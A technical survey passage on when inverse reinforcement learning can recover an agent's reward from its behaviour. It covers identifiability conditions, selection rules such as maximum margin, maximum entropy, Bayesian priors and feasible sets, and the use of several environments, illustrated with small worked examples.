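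Kim and colleagues consider a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they move through a maze with cheese, scents and traps. They advise designing the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

This advice relies on their theorem, which assumes that the agent takes a deadline into account, but a mouse may not know when the session will end. Staying still must also leave the state unchanged. If the mouse gets hungrier while it waits and its hunger affects what it values, the observer has to include hunger in the state, so waiting is no longer a self-transition.

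### Random outcomes

When actions have random outcomes, aperiodicity doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered. The four-cell grid becomes aperiodic if every move fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. But the agent still can't influence which diagonal it will be on next, so its optimal behaviour doesn't reveal a bonus for one diagonal, even with a deadline.

Cao and colleagues extend the theory to random transitions and to any known end reward $g(s)$. Their method starts from the last decision, where the only future value is the end reward. Rearranging the softmax formula for that decision gives

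$$R(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda \log \pi_{T-1}(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s'),$$

where $\pi_{T-1}$ is the policy at the last decision and $v(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ with one decision left. The last decision thus settles how the actions in each state compare, and leaves $n$ unknown values of $v$.

Earlier decisions give equations for $v$. For every fixed sequence of actions, the value of the starting state equals a known number plus a sum of the $v(s)$, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. This value is the same for every sequence, so setting the expressions for two sequences equal gives a linear equation.

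Cao and colleagues state two conditions for these equations to be enough:

- **Full access** means that the agent has a positive probability of being in each state when it makes its last decision.
- **Full action rank** means that the vectors of expected visits for the different action sequences have rank $n$.

If the process has both full access and full action rank, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant, provided some unchanging reward fits the behaviour. If it has full access but not full action rank, hidden changes other than adding a constant remain. In the grid where moves fail half the time, the expected time on each diagonal is the same for every sequence of actions, so the rank is at most 3.

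Aperiodicity is also enough to recover the reward in a strongly connected process if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The same condition extends the linked-states rule to random transitions.

### A process with three states

Cao and colleagues illustrate the deterministic case with states A, B and C. From A the agent can move to B or C, from B it can only return to A, and from C it can only go to B. The two basic cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so the process is aperiodic.

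For a start with cycles of lengths $q$ and $r$ that have no common divisor above 1, they prove that a horizon of $d + qr$ is enough, where $d$ is the largest number of moves needed to reach any state. Here that gives $1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. They consider four of the paths that an agent can take from A:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
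| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The counts have rank 3, so the process has full action rank. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, there is no discounting, and $\lambda = 1$. The second and third paths differ only in their final state, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $R(B) - R(C)$. For the fourth path and the first, the same log ratio is $R(A) + R(B) - 2R(C)$. Subtracting $R(B) - R(C)$ from this leaves $R(A) - R(C)$, so the observer now knows all three rewards up to a constant.

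The bound of 7 is sufficient but not the smallest possible, because with five decisions the paths A B A B A, A B A C B and A C B A C already have counts of rank 3.

On an infinite horizon the observer could not have done this, even with a state-only reward. The choice at A links B to C, but nothing links either of them to A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to the reward of B and 0.1 to that of C while subtracting 0.9 from that of A doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that acts forever. But if the agent starts in A and makes only two decisions, its first decision reveals the change, because going to B leaves its total discounted reward the same as before, while going to C lowers it by 0.81.

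### A test for any finite-horizon process

Kim and colleagues left two main questions open: when processes with random transitions are weakly identifiable, if ever, and what decides strong identifiability when the graph isn't strongly connected. For such graphs they had only a slower test for coverability, a property they considered sufficient but not necessary. Cao and colleagues then proved that full access, which amounts to the same property, is necessary in every process.

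Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning true objectives*, answer both questions with linear algebra. A change $d$ of the reward is hidden if there are numbers $w_t(s)$, with $w_T = 0$, such that

$$d(s,a) = w_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w_{t+1}(s')$$

for every action, every step before the deadline and every state that the agent could be in at that step. The left-hand side does not depend on $t$, because the reward is constant over time. The equations are linear, so a computer can find all their solutions. The process is strongly identifiable exactly when the solutions for $d$ have only one dimension, which is the constant.

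This test works for random transitions and for graphs that aren't strongly connected, and it runs in polynomial time. The rank condition of Cao and colleagues involves every sequence of actions, about 268 million of them in a five-by-five grid with four actions and 15 decisions. For the same grid, the equations above have at most 1,500 rows and 475 unknowns.

To test weak identifiability, Shehab and colleagues check whether each hidden change adds the same amount to all trajectories from the same start. This check gives a definite answer for any process, but the number of trajectories can grow exponentially. It also has to be run separately for each process, and doesn't describe in general which random processes pass.

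A five-by-five grid passed the test for strong identifiability from any starting cell when the agent made 15 decisions. Moves in this grid succeed 90% of the time and otherwise take the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leave it in place. Strong identifiability implies weak identifiability, so a process with random transitions can be weakly identifiable too. With self-transitions removed, the grid was no longer strongly identifiable. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, even when chance picks the destination.

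The reward could not be recovered in two other layouts, for different reasons. In one, the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced it to walk up the left-hand column before it could go anywhere else. In both, the rewards in those cells could change without affecting the agent's behaviour.

Knowing more about the form of the reward can make it identifiable even when the layout would otherwise prevent this. Shehab and colleagues assumed that the agent's reward in the walled grid was a weighted sum of its distances from a burger joint and a charging station, and that only the weights were unknown. The reward was then identifiable up to a constant in all four placements of the landmarks they tried, and in three of them the observer could recover the constant too. The constant can't be recovered if the landmarks are in opposite corners,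 because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell.

In continuous spaces, the zero-curvature test of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can serve the same purpose if the features of the reward don't change over time. They show that the curvature in a given direction measures how much the agent's choices affect its expected total of the corresponding reward, so it is zero only if those choices have no effect.

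### Rewards that change now and then

The assumption that the reward never changes is often too strong, but allowing it to change at every step brings back all the ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending the final stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new stretch and repeats. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Making each stretch as long as possible never forces extra changes elsewhere, because shaping the earlier reward can offset whatever values the later one implies at the boundary.

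The smallest number of changes may not be the true number, especially when data are limited. In a test on a five-by-five grid with 50 decisions per episode, the reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given either the exact policy or 8 million observed trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

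## How do inverse reinforcement learning algorithms choose among the rewards that fit?

An observer who looks for the explanation with the fewest reward changes is using a selection rule. The observer can't tell from the data that the agent's reward rarely changed, but has to prefer some explanations to others. Every algorithm that returns a single reward relies on such a preference. Some designers state theirs, while in other algorithms the preference is a side effect of the optimisation method.

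### The largest margin

Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. For state-only rewards, their linear programme is

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne \text{best}} \Big[(P_{\text{best}} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} R\Big](s) \;-\; \eta \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

where $R$ must satisfy the inequalities of the feasible reward set and no reward may exceed a limit $R_{\max}$ in size. The term in square brackets is an alternative's optimality gap divided by $\gamma$, and the minimum picks the closest competitor in each state. The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which tends to push many rewards to exactly zero.

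For the agent in the two-state process that goes to B and stays there, the objective is $2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \eta\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)$. The best solution gives B the highest reward allowed and A the lowest if the penalty $\eta$ is below 2, and sets both rewards to zero if $\eta$ is above 2. Ng and Russell suggested setting $\eta$ just below the value at which every reward becomes zero, but here any smaller $\eta$ gives the same answer.

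In the four-cell grid, the behaviour of an agent that goes to cell 2 whenever it can and otherwise to cell 1 implies only that $R(2) \ge R(4)$ and $R(1) \ge R(3)$. With $\eta$ below 2, the programme gives cells 1 and 2 the maximum reward and cells 3 and 4 the minimum. It therefore makes cells 1 and 2 equally good, which nothing in the behaviour supports, and makes the agent's two preferences equally strong, even if one is a thousand times stronger.

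The rule assumes that the agent's choices were clearly better than the alternatives and that its reward is simple. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) refined the rule in *Maximum Margin Planning* by requiring a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the observer's description of the task always omits something the agent cared about. The demonstration may then not be clearly better than the alternatives under any reward the observer considers.

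### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows how to imitate an agent without determining its reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, where $\theta$ contains the weights. For a driver, the features might be speed, lane and distance from the car in front. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. An imitator that matches the agent's feature totals earns the same expected reward as the agent, whatever the weights are.

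The algorithm in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" keeps a list of candidate policies. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every candidate by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a small advantage. Some mixture of the candidates then nearly matches the demonstrator's feature expectations.

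The mixture need not behave like the demonstrator. The entropy-regularised agent that earns 1 for each step begun in B moves to B, or stays there, 71% of the time. If it starts in A, its expected discounted number of steps begun in B is 6.4. An imitator could toss a weighted coin once, then go to B forever with probability 71% and otherwise stay in A forever. Its expected discounted number of steps begun in B is also 6.4, so it collects the same expected reward, but it never switches state after the first step. Its two plans are both optimal only if A and B are equally good, so an observer who assumed the imitator was exactly optimal would conclude that it has no preference between A and B.

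### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the same feature totals, so Ziebart and colleagues added a rule for choosing one. In the version they published in 2010, which they called maximum causal entropy, the observer picks the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E.$$

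The justification comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that one should choose the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to the data. Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers gives the softmax policy of an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$, and the multipliers are the reward weights $\theta$. An algorithm can find these weights by repeatedly computing the softmax policy for the current weights and moving the weights in the direction $\mu_E - \mu(\pi)$. Rawat and Rust show that this is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed actions.

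In the coin example, with one feature for each state, the most random policy that matches the totals moves to B or stays there 71% of the time. The corresponding weights differ by 1, which is correct. But the method uses only the totals, so it would return the same weights if the demonstrator had tossed a coin once and kept to the result.

Jaynes's maximum entropy principle selects a policy, and it selects a reward only if different weights always produce different policies. If each state-action pair has its own weight, the feature totals completely determine the demonstrator's policy, so the principle isn't needed to select one. Rewards that differ only by averaged potential shaping then fit equally well, and the optimisation method determines which of them the algorithm returns.

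Gradient ascent on the likelihood that starts with all rewards at zero ends at the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares. A hidden change to the reward leaves the likelihood the same, so the gradient has no component in any hidden direction and the algorithm never moves in one. If a neural network represents the reward, or the starting point is different, the algorithm can end at another reward that fits just as well.

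### Where the trajectory formula goes wrong

The first version of the method, which Ziebart and colleagues published in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. For environments with random transitions they used the approximation

$$\Pr(\tau) \;\propto\; e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$. In the uniformly random process described earlier, this formula gives a distribution of trajectories that no policy could produce. When the agent does have some influence, the formula also distorts its attitude to risk.

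In a single decision with $\lambda = 1$, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0, so an entropy-regularised agent chooses each half the time. Under the trajectory formula, the safe trajectory has weight $e^0 = 1$ and the risky ones have a combined weight of $\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^{-2} \approx 3.76$. The formula therefore predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time. It also predicts that 98% of the gambles succeed, when the true rate is 50%, because it gives more weight to outcomes with higher rewards.

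Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. It arises because the entropy of a trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, which the agent doesn't control. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's choices. The two entropies are equal when transitions are deterministic.

An observer who uses the wrong formula also infers the wrong reward. They would have to subtract $\log 3.76 \approx 1.32$ from the reward of the risky action to explain why the agent gambles only half the time, and would wrongly conclude that a risk-neutral agent dislikes gambling.

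Kang traces the same trajectory model into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm of Fu and colleagues. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learner, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. The classifier scores each transition by

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

and $g$ is meant to be the reward, with $h$ absorbing any shaping. Kang shows that if transitions are deterministic and training ends perfectly, the whole score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which an observer could have obtained by counting actions. The method then has to split this number into reward and shaping. If $g$ may depend on the action, every choice of $h$ has a $g$ that completes the score, and only the details of training decide which pair comes out.

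### Priors

The method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The observer starts with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each reward before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that reward would have acted as observed. The agent is assumed to choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. Because $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal Q-function, the agent can make mistakes but plans as if all its later actions will be optimal.

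More data narrow the posterior distribution over rewards only in directions that affect behaviour. If two rewards differ only by a change that does not affect behaviour, every possible observation is equally likely under both, so their relative probability remains the one set by the prior.

The randomising agent from the earlier worked example stays in A with probability 0.25 and in B with probability 0.5, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the observer treats it as entropy-regularised and gives its four rewards independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance. After unlimited observation, the posterior mean is the reward function with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the behaviour. The variance of the reward for staying in either state falls to 25% of its prior value, but the variance of the reward for switching out of either state falls only to 75%.

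According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the margin rule amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favours rewards with many zeros. Combined with the entropy-regularised model, this prior doesn't select a single reward even in the two-state example. One reward that fits the behaviour gives −0.91 for staying in A, −0.19 for staying in B and zero for both switches. Another gives −0.69 for staying in A, 0.41 for switching out of A and zero for both actions in B. The absolute values in each reward add up to 1.10, the lowest total among rewards that fit, so the two are equally probable under the prior.

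A prior that looks neutral about rewards can also strongly favour some behaviours over others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this point about the common uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Some policies are optimal for a much larger share of these rewards than others. The table gives the shares for the two-state process with $\gamma = 0.9$.

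| Optimal policy | Share of rewards between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | 34% |
| Go to A and stay there | 34% |
| Always switch | 29% |
| Always stay | 3% |

Always staying is rarely optimal, because a patient agent moves to the better state unless the two are almost equally good or moving is heavily penalised. An observer with this prior therefore starts almost certain that the agent won't always stay where it is.

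Lazzati and Metelli replace the prior with one under which every deterministic policy is equally likely. They then choose the policy that is optimal for the average of the rewards that fit, within a bounded set. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this policy also has the highest average value over those rewards. They derive a formula for this average of the rewards and show how to estimate it efficiently from recorded demonstrations. Weighting all policies equally is still an assumption, and splitting one state into two identical ones would change what those weights mean.

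### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, Kang explains, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification. Suppose the chosen action in state $s$ is $a_s$ and its reward is zero. The formula for the rewards that fit then becomes an equation for the values alone:

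$$v(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_s)\, v(s') - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

This equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason the Bellman equation does. Once the values are known, the same formula gives all the other rewards.

For the randomising agent, setting the reward for switching to zero gives $v(A) = 0.9\,v(B) + 0.288$ and $v(B) = 0.9\,v(A) + 0.693$, so $v(A) = 4.80$ and $v(B) = 5.01$. The reward for staying is then $-1.386 + 0.1 \times 4.80 = -0.91$ in A and $-0.693 + 0.1 \times 5.01 = -0.19$ in B. The table compares this reward function with those chosen by four other rules. All five reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly.

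| Rule | $R$(A, stay) | $R$(A, switch) | $R$(B, stay) | $R$(B, switch) | $v(B) - v(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are zero | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Switching earns zero | −0.91 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Staying earns zero | 0 | 7.34 | 0 | −6.24 | −6.93 |
| Rewards in each state average zero | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

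The rewards in the first row are the logarithms of the action probabilities, as before. If switching earns zero, staying earns a slightly negative reward, especially in A. If staying earns zero, leaving A earns a large positive reward, leaving B earns a large negative one, and A has a much higher value than B. The averaging rule is a case of a condition that Rawat and Rust attribute to van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who assume that the observer knows some policy with an expected reward of zero in every state. Here that policy picks both actions equally often.

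Kang calls fixing an action's reward a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward of the required form fits every policy that gives each action positive probability. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because the inferred rewards are wrong if the assumed ones are. These views are compatible because no behaviour in this environment could contradict the assumption, which also means that a perfect fit is no evidence for it. The observer assumes one number for each state, and only one of these numbers can be treated as the harmless constant.

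The assumption is more convincing when it describes something the observer knows independently. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues modelled people reading serialised fiction online. A reader who gives up a story gets nothing more from it, so Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving, and the value of everything afterwards, to zero. This is easier to defend than assuming that staying in a state always earns zero, although the value of leaving may still vary because a reader may have better alternatives on some evenings than on others.

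### Keeping the whole set

An observer can also report the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues described this set explicitly in 2021 for an exactly optimal demonstrator. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits them with the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it on an infinite horizon. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) found how many samples any method needs when the agent makes a fixed number of decisions $T$.

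They measure the error of an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the true one. To compute it, take each reward in either set, find the nearest reward in the other set, and record the largest distance that occurs. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, an observer needs a number of samples of at least the order of

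$$\frac{T^3 n k}{\epsilon^2}\left(n + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For each sample, the observer may choose any state, action and step, and sees one next state and one of the demonstrator's actions. Spreading the samples evenly achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of decisions takes eight times as many. For a large process, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, because the observer has to estimate a distribution over next states for every action.

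The bound concerns how accurately the observer can locate the edges of the set, not how large the set is.

This approach also works less well when the observer restricts the reward. Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the transition probabilities moves the unrestricted set only slightly, but can move the set of state-only rewards far. In a version of their example, one action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, while the agent's preferred action reaches the good state slightly more often. The observer correctly infers that the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad state's. If an estimation error puts the preferred action's probability of reaching the good state slightly below one half, the observer infers the opposite. A reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one fits the true process, but the nearest reward that fits the estimated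 process gives both states zero. Unrestricted rewards avoid this jump because a small adjustment to one action's reward can compensate for the error.

An observer can also choose among rewards by requiring the reward to stay constant over time, or requiring every inferior action to be worse than the best one by some minimum margin. Both requirements help when the transitions are known, but they too can make the answer unstable when the transitions are estimated from data.

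Observers with only recorded demonstrations never see what the untried actions do, so *Offline Inverse RL* estimates two sets, one inside the feasible set and one around it. *Reward Compatibility (2025)* describes these as the tightest inner and outer sets that an observer can learn from such data.

Several imperfect agents can narrow the set of rewards that fit, even if none of them is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each agent's return falls short of optimal. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards that satisfy all these limits. Constant rewards always do, so the researchers then choose the reward with the largest difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a deliberately poor baseline policy.

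Like the largest-margin rule, this one tends to give extreme answers. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state process starts in A, goes to B and stays there, and the baseline acts at random. If the four rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require, the rule puts the whole reward on staying in B.

The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the pooled behaviour of agents that all missed most of the shortcuts. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model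 learned from them to score responses. Trained with the researchers' method, the model preferred a fully correct response to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% with the maximum-entropy method. Both tests depend on sensible limits for the demonstrators' losses. When the limits are unknown, the researchers tune them.

### Choosing a reward for a stated use

An observer who has to act on a single reward can choose the one that would do the least harm if it were wrong. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask the observer to state first how the reward will be used. That use determines an error $d(r, r')$, which measures the harm of relying on $r$ when the true reward is $r'$. The observer then picks the reward whose largest error over the feasible set is smallest. This reward is the centre of the smallest ball that contains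 the set, with distance measured by the error.

The centre may lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli describe a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. The safest guess for the driver's speed on an ordinary day is 75 km/h, which is never off by more than 25, whereas a guess of 50 or 100 would be either right or off by 50. But the guess of 75 follows from a reward that the observer knows to be false.

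If the error behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing the centre of the set can at best halve the worst error of an arbitrary choice from it. The gain can be larger when the reward is used for planning. If the feasible set includes the zero reward, a planner who picks it has no reason to prefer any policy and may adopt the worst one. Another reward in the set may lead to good behaviour whichever reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli show that in such cases the worst error can fall from the maximum possible to zero.

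In the randomising example, suppose the observer wants to know how much more the agent would value starting in B than starting in A. Subtracting the formulas for the two switching rewards gives

$$v(B) - v(A) = \frac{0.405 + R(B,\text{switch}) - R(A,\text{switch})}{1.9}.$$

If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, this difference can be anywhere from −0.84 to 1.27. The choice that minimises the worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.21. Setting the reward for switching to zero gives the same value. The midpoint may be wrong by as much as 1.05, so the observer can't tell which starting point the agent would prefer.

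Lazzati and Metelli apply the same idea to predicting which of two policies an agent prefers, and by how much. Their algorithm finds the reward in the feasible set that most favours the first policy and the one that most favours the second, then averages them. The error in the predicted preference is at most half the difference between the predictions from those two rewards. The observer can calculate this limit in advance and use it to decide whether the averaged reward is good enough, provided the assumptions behind the feasible set are correct.

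In Lazzati and Metelli's simulation, an agent moves along a road and may meet a ball, a square or a triangle, whose true rewards are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The evidence consists of six demonstrations and comparisons. The agent truly prefers steering left to steering right by 0.39, and the algorithm estimates 0.20. The error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.82, because the evidence allows any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The estimate has the right sign, but the guarantee didn't ensure this. The inferred rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.02, which wrongly rank the square above the triangle. The method would require a new reward for any other question, because the centre of the set depends on how the observer measures the error.

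## Can watching the agent in other environments settle the reward?

An observer who has watched a driver only when the driver was late, and has seen them speed, can't tell whether they always speed. The observer could watch the same driver on an ordinary day instead of looking for the least harmful guess.

Each environment has its own set of hidden reward changes. If agents with the same reward act in several environments, the observer can rule out every change that would affect behaviour in at least one of them. The observer can never rule out adding a constant this way, provided the agent can't influence when its task ends. "Environment" here includes the discount factor as well as the transitions, because both affect which changes are hidden.

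### Two randomising agents

Cao and colleagues prove when two entropy-regularised agents are enough. The agents have the same reward and the same known $\lambda$, but their discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ differ, or their transition probabilities $P$ and $\tilde P$ do. A change that is hidden in both environments must be an averaged shaping term in each, so there must be functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ with

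$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, in which case both are. Their theorem states that the observer of a value-distinguishing pair either recovers the reward up to a constant or finds that no reward fits both agents.

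The proof applies the formula for the rewards that fit to each agent. Both versions must give the same reward, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s).$$

The observer knows the left-hand side. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the equation gives a system of $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, the values of $v$ and $\tilde v$. If the pair is value-distinguishing, any two solutions differ only by constants, so $v$ and therefore the reward are determined up to a constant.

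In the earlier two-state process, for example, three different rewards could each explain an agent that stays in A 25% of the time and in B 50% of the time when $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows how often agents with these rewards would stay in each state if they were less patient.

| Reward, by its values at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Stays in A / B, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Stays in A / B, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Stays in A / B, $\gamma = 0$ |
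|---|---|---|---|
| $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 0$ | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% |
| $v(A) = 1$, $v(B) = 0$ | 25% / 50% | 19% / 59% | 12% / 71% |
| $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 1.221$ | 25% / 50% | 34% / 39% | 50% / 25% |

An agent with $\gamma = 0$ cares only about immediate rewards, so its log-odds equal the differences between those rewards. Suppose it stays in A 12% of the time, which makes its log-odds of staying about −2.0. The patient agent's log-odds are −1.1. The difference of 0.9 must come from future rewards, and it equals $0.9\,(v(A) - v(B))$, so A is worth 1 more than B to the patient agent, which fits only the second reward in the table.

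The calculation becomes unreliable if the environments are too similar. In the two-state process, solving for $v(A) - v(B)$ involves dividing by $\gamma - \tilde\gamma$, so with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error in the estimated log-probabilities can grow about 90-fold. In general, Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the system's largest singular value with its second smallest (the smallest is always zero because of the constant). If the ratio is very large, the system is nearly singular, and small errors in the estimated policies or transitions can produce large errors in the reward.

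A test of the method used a randomly generated process with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. Given a second policy as well, with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

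A second environment can also reveal that the assumptions are wrong. In a single environment, every policy that gives each action positive probability fits some state-action reward. With two environments, there are usually more equations than unknowns, so there may be no reward that fits both policies. In the two-state process, the only check is that the log-odds of staying in A plus the log-odds of staying in B must be the same for both agents.

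### A test that needs only the transitions

The value-distinguishing condition refers to all possible functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, which makes it awkward to check. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma P_{a_1} & I - \tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma P_{a_k} & I - \tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

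The matrix has $2n$ columns, but its rank can't be $2n$ because watching the agents never determines the constant added to the reward. Each unit by which the rank falls short of $2n-1$ leaves one more free parameter in the reward. For three agents, the matrix has another block of columns and the required rank is $3n-1$. The observer can run this test before watching any agent.

If the two agents face the same transitions and differ only in their discount factors, the condition for recovering a state-action reward is simply that the differences $P_a - P_{a_0}$, stacked vertically, have rank $n-1$. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same test as for recovering a state-only reward from one agent. When transitions are deterministic, this condition holds exactly when all the states are linked.

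When the transitions are estimated, a tiny error can raise the rank and make it misleading. Suppose each estimated matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true environments pass the test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)$. The number of samples needed to reach a given $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

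Random environments easily meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated processes with 18 states and 5 actions from 100 random seeds, and every one had the required rank of 35. A 10-by-10 grid in which the agent stays put when it walks into the outer wall also met the condition. Some moves in this grid sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Changing how often this happened from 40% to 20% was enough to recover the reward, and so was changing only the discount factor.

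An investment model did much worse. Its state combined a firm's capital with a productivity level that the firm couldn't influence, each with 20 possible values. With two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, which leaves 248 free numbers. Productivity plays the same role as the weather did for the tourist, so adding more environments would never remove all the extra freedom. Rolland and colleagues did recover the reward exactly, including the constant, when they assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, with only the three weights unknown.

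### Two environments for the four-cell grid

With a state-only reward, a second discount factor doesn't help in the four-cell grid. The function $w$ must equal some $x$ on cells 1 and 3 and some $y$ on cells 2 and 4. Because the agent has to change diagonals at every step, the hidden change adds $x - \gamma y$ to the first diagonal and $y - \gamma x$ to the second. For any $\gamma$ below 1, $x$ and $y$ can be chosen to make these two amounts any pair of numbers, so the same hidden changes are possible at every discount factor. For example, a bonus of 1 on cells 1 and 3 alone corresponds to $x = 5.26$ and $y = 4.74$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, and to $x = 1.33$ and $y = 0.67$ when $\gamma = 0.5$.

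Changing the transitions helps, since one optional self-transition links the diagonals. Suppose a wall in a second grid blocks the move from cell 1 to cell 4, so an agent that tries it stays in cell 1. Watching the agent in the second grid alone is then enough to recover the state-only reward up to a constant.

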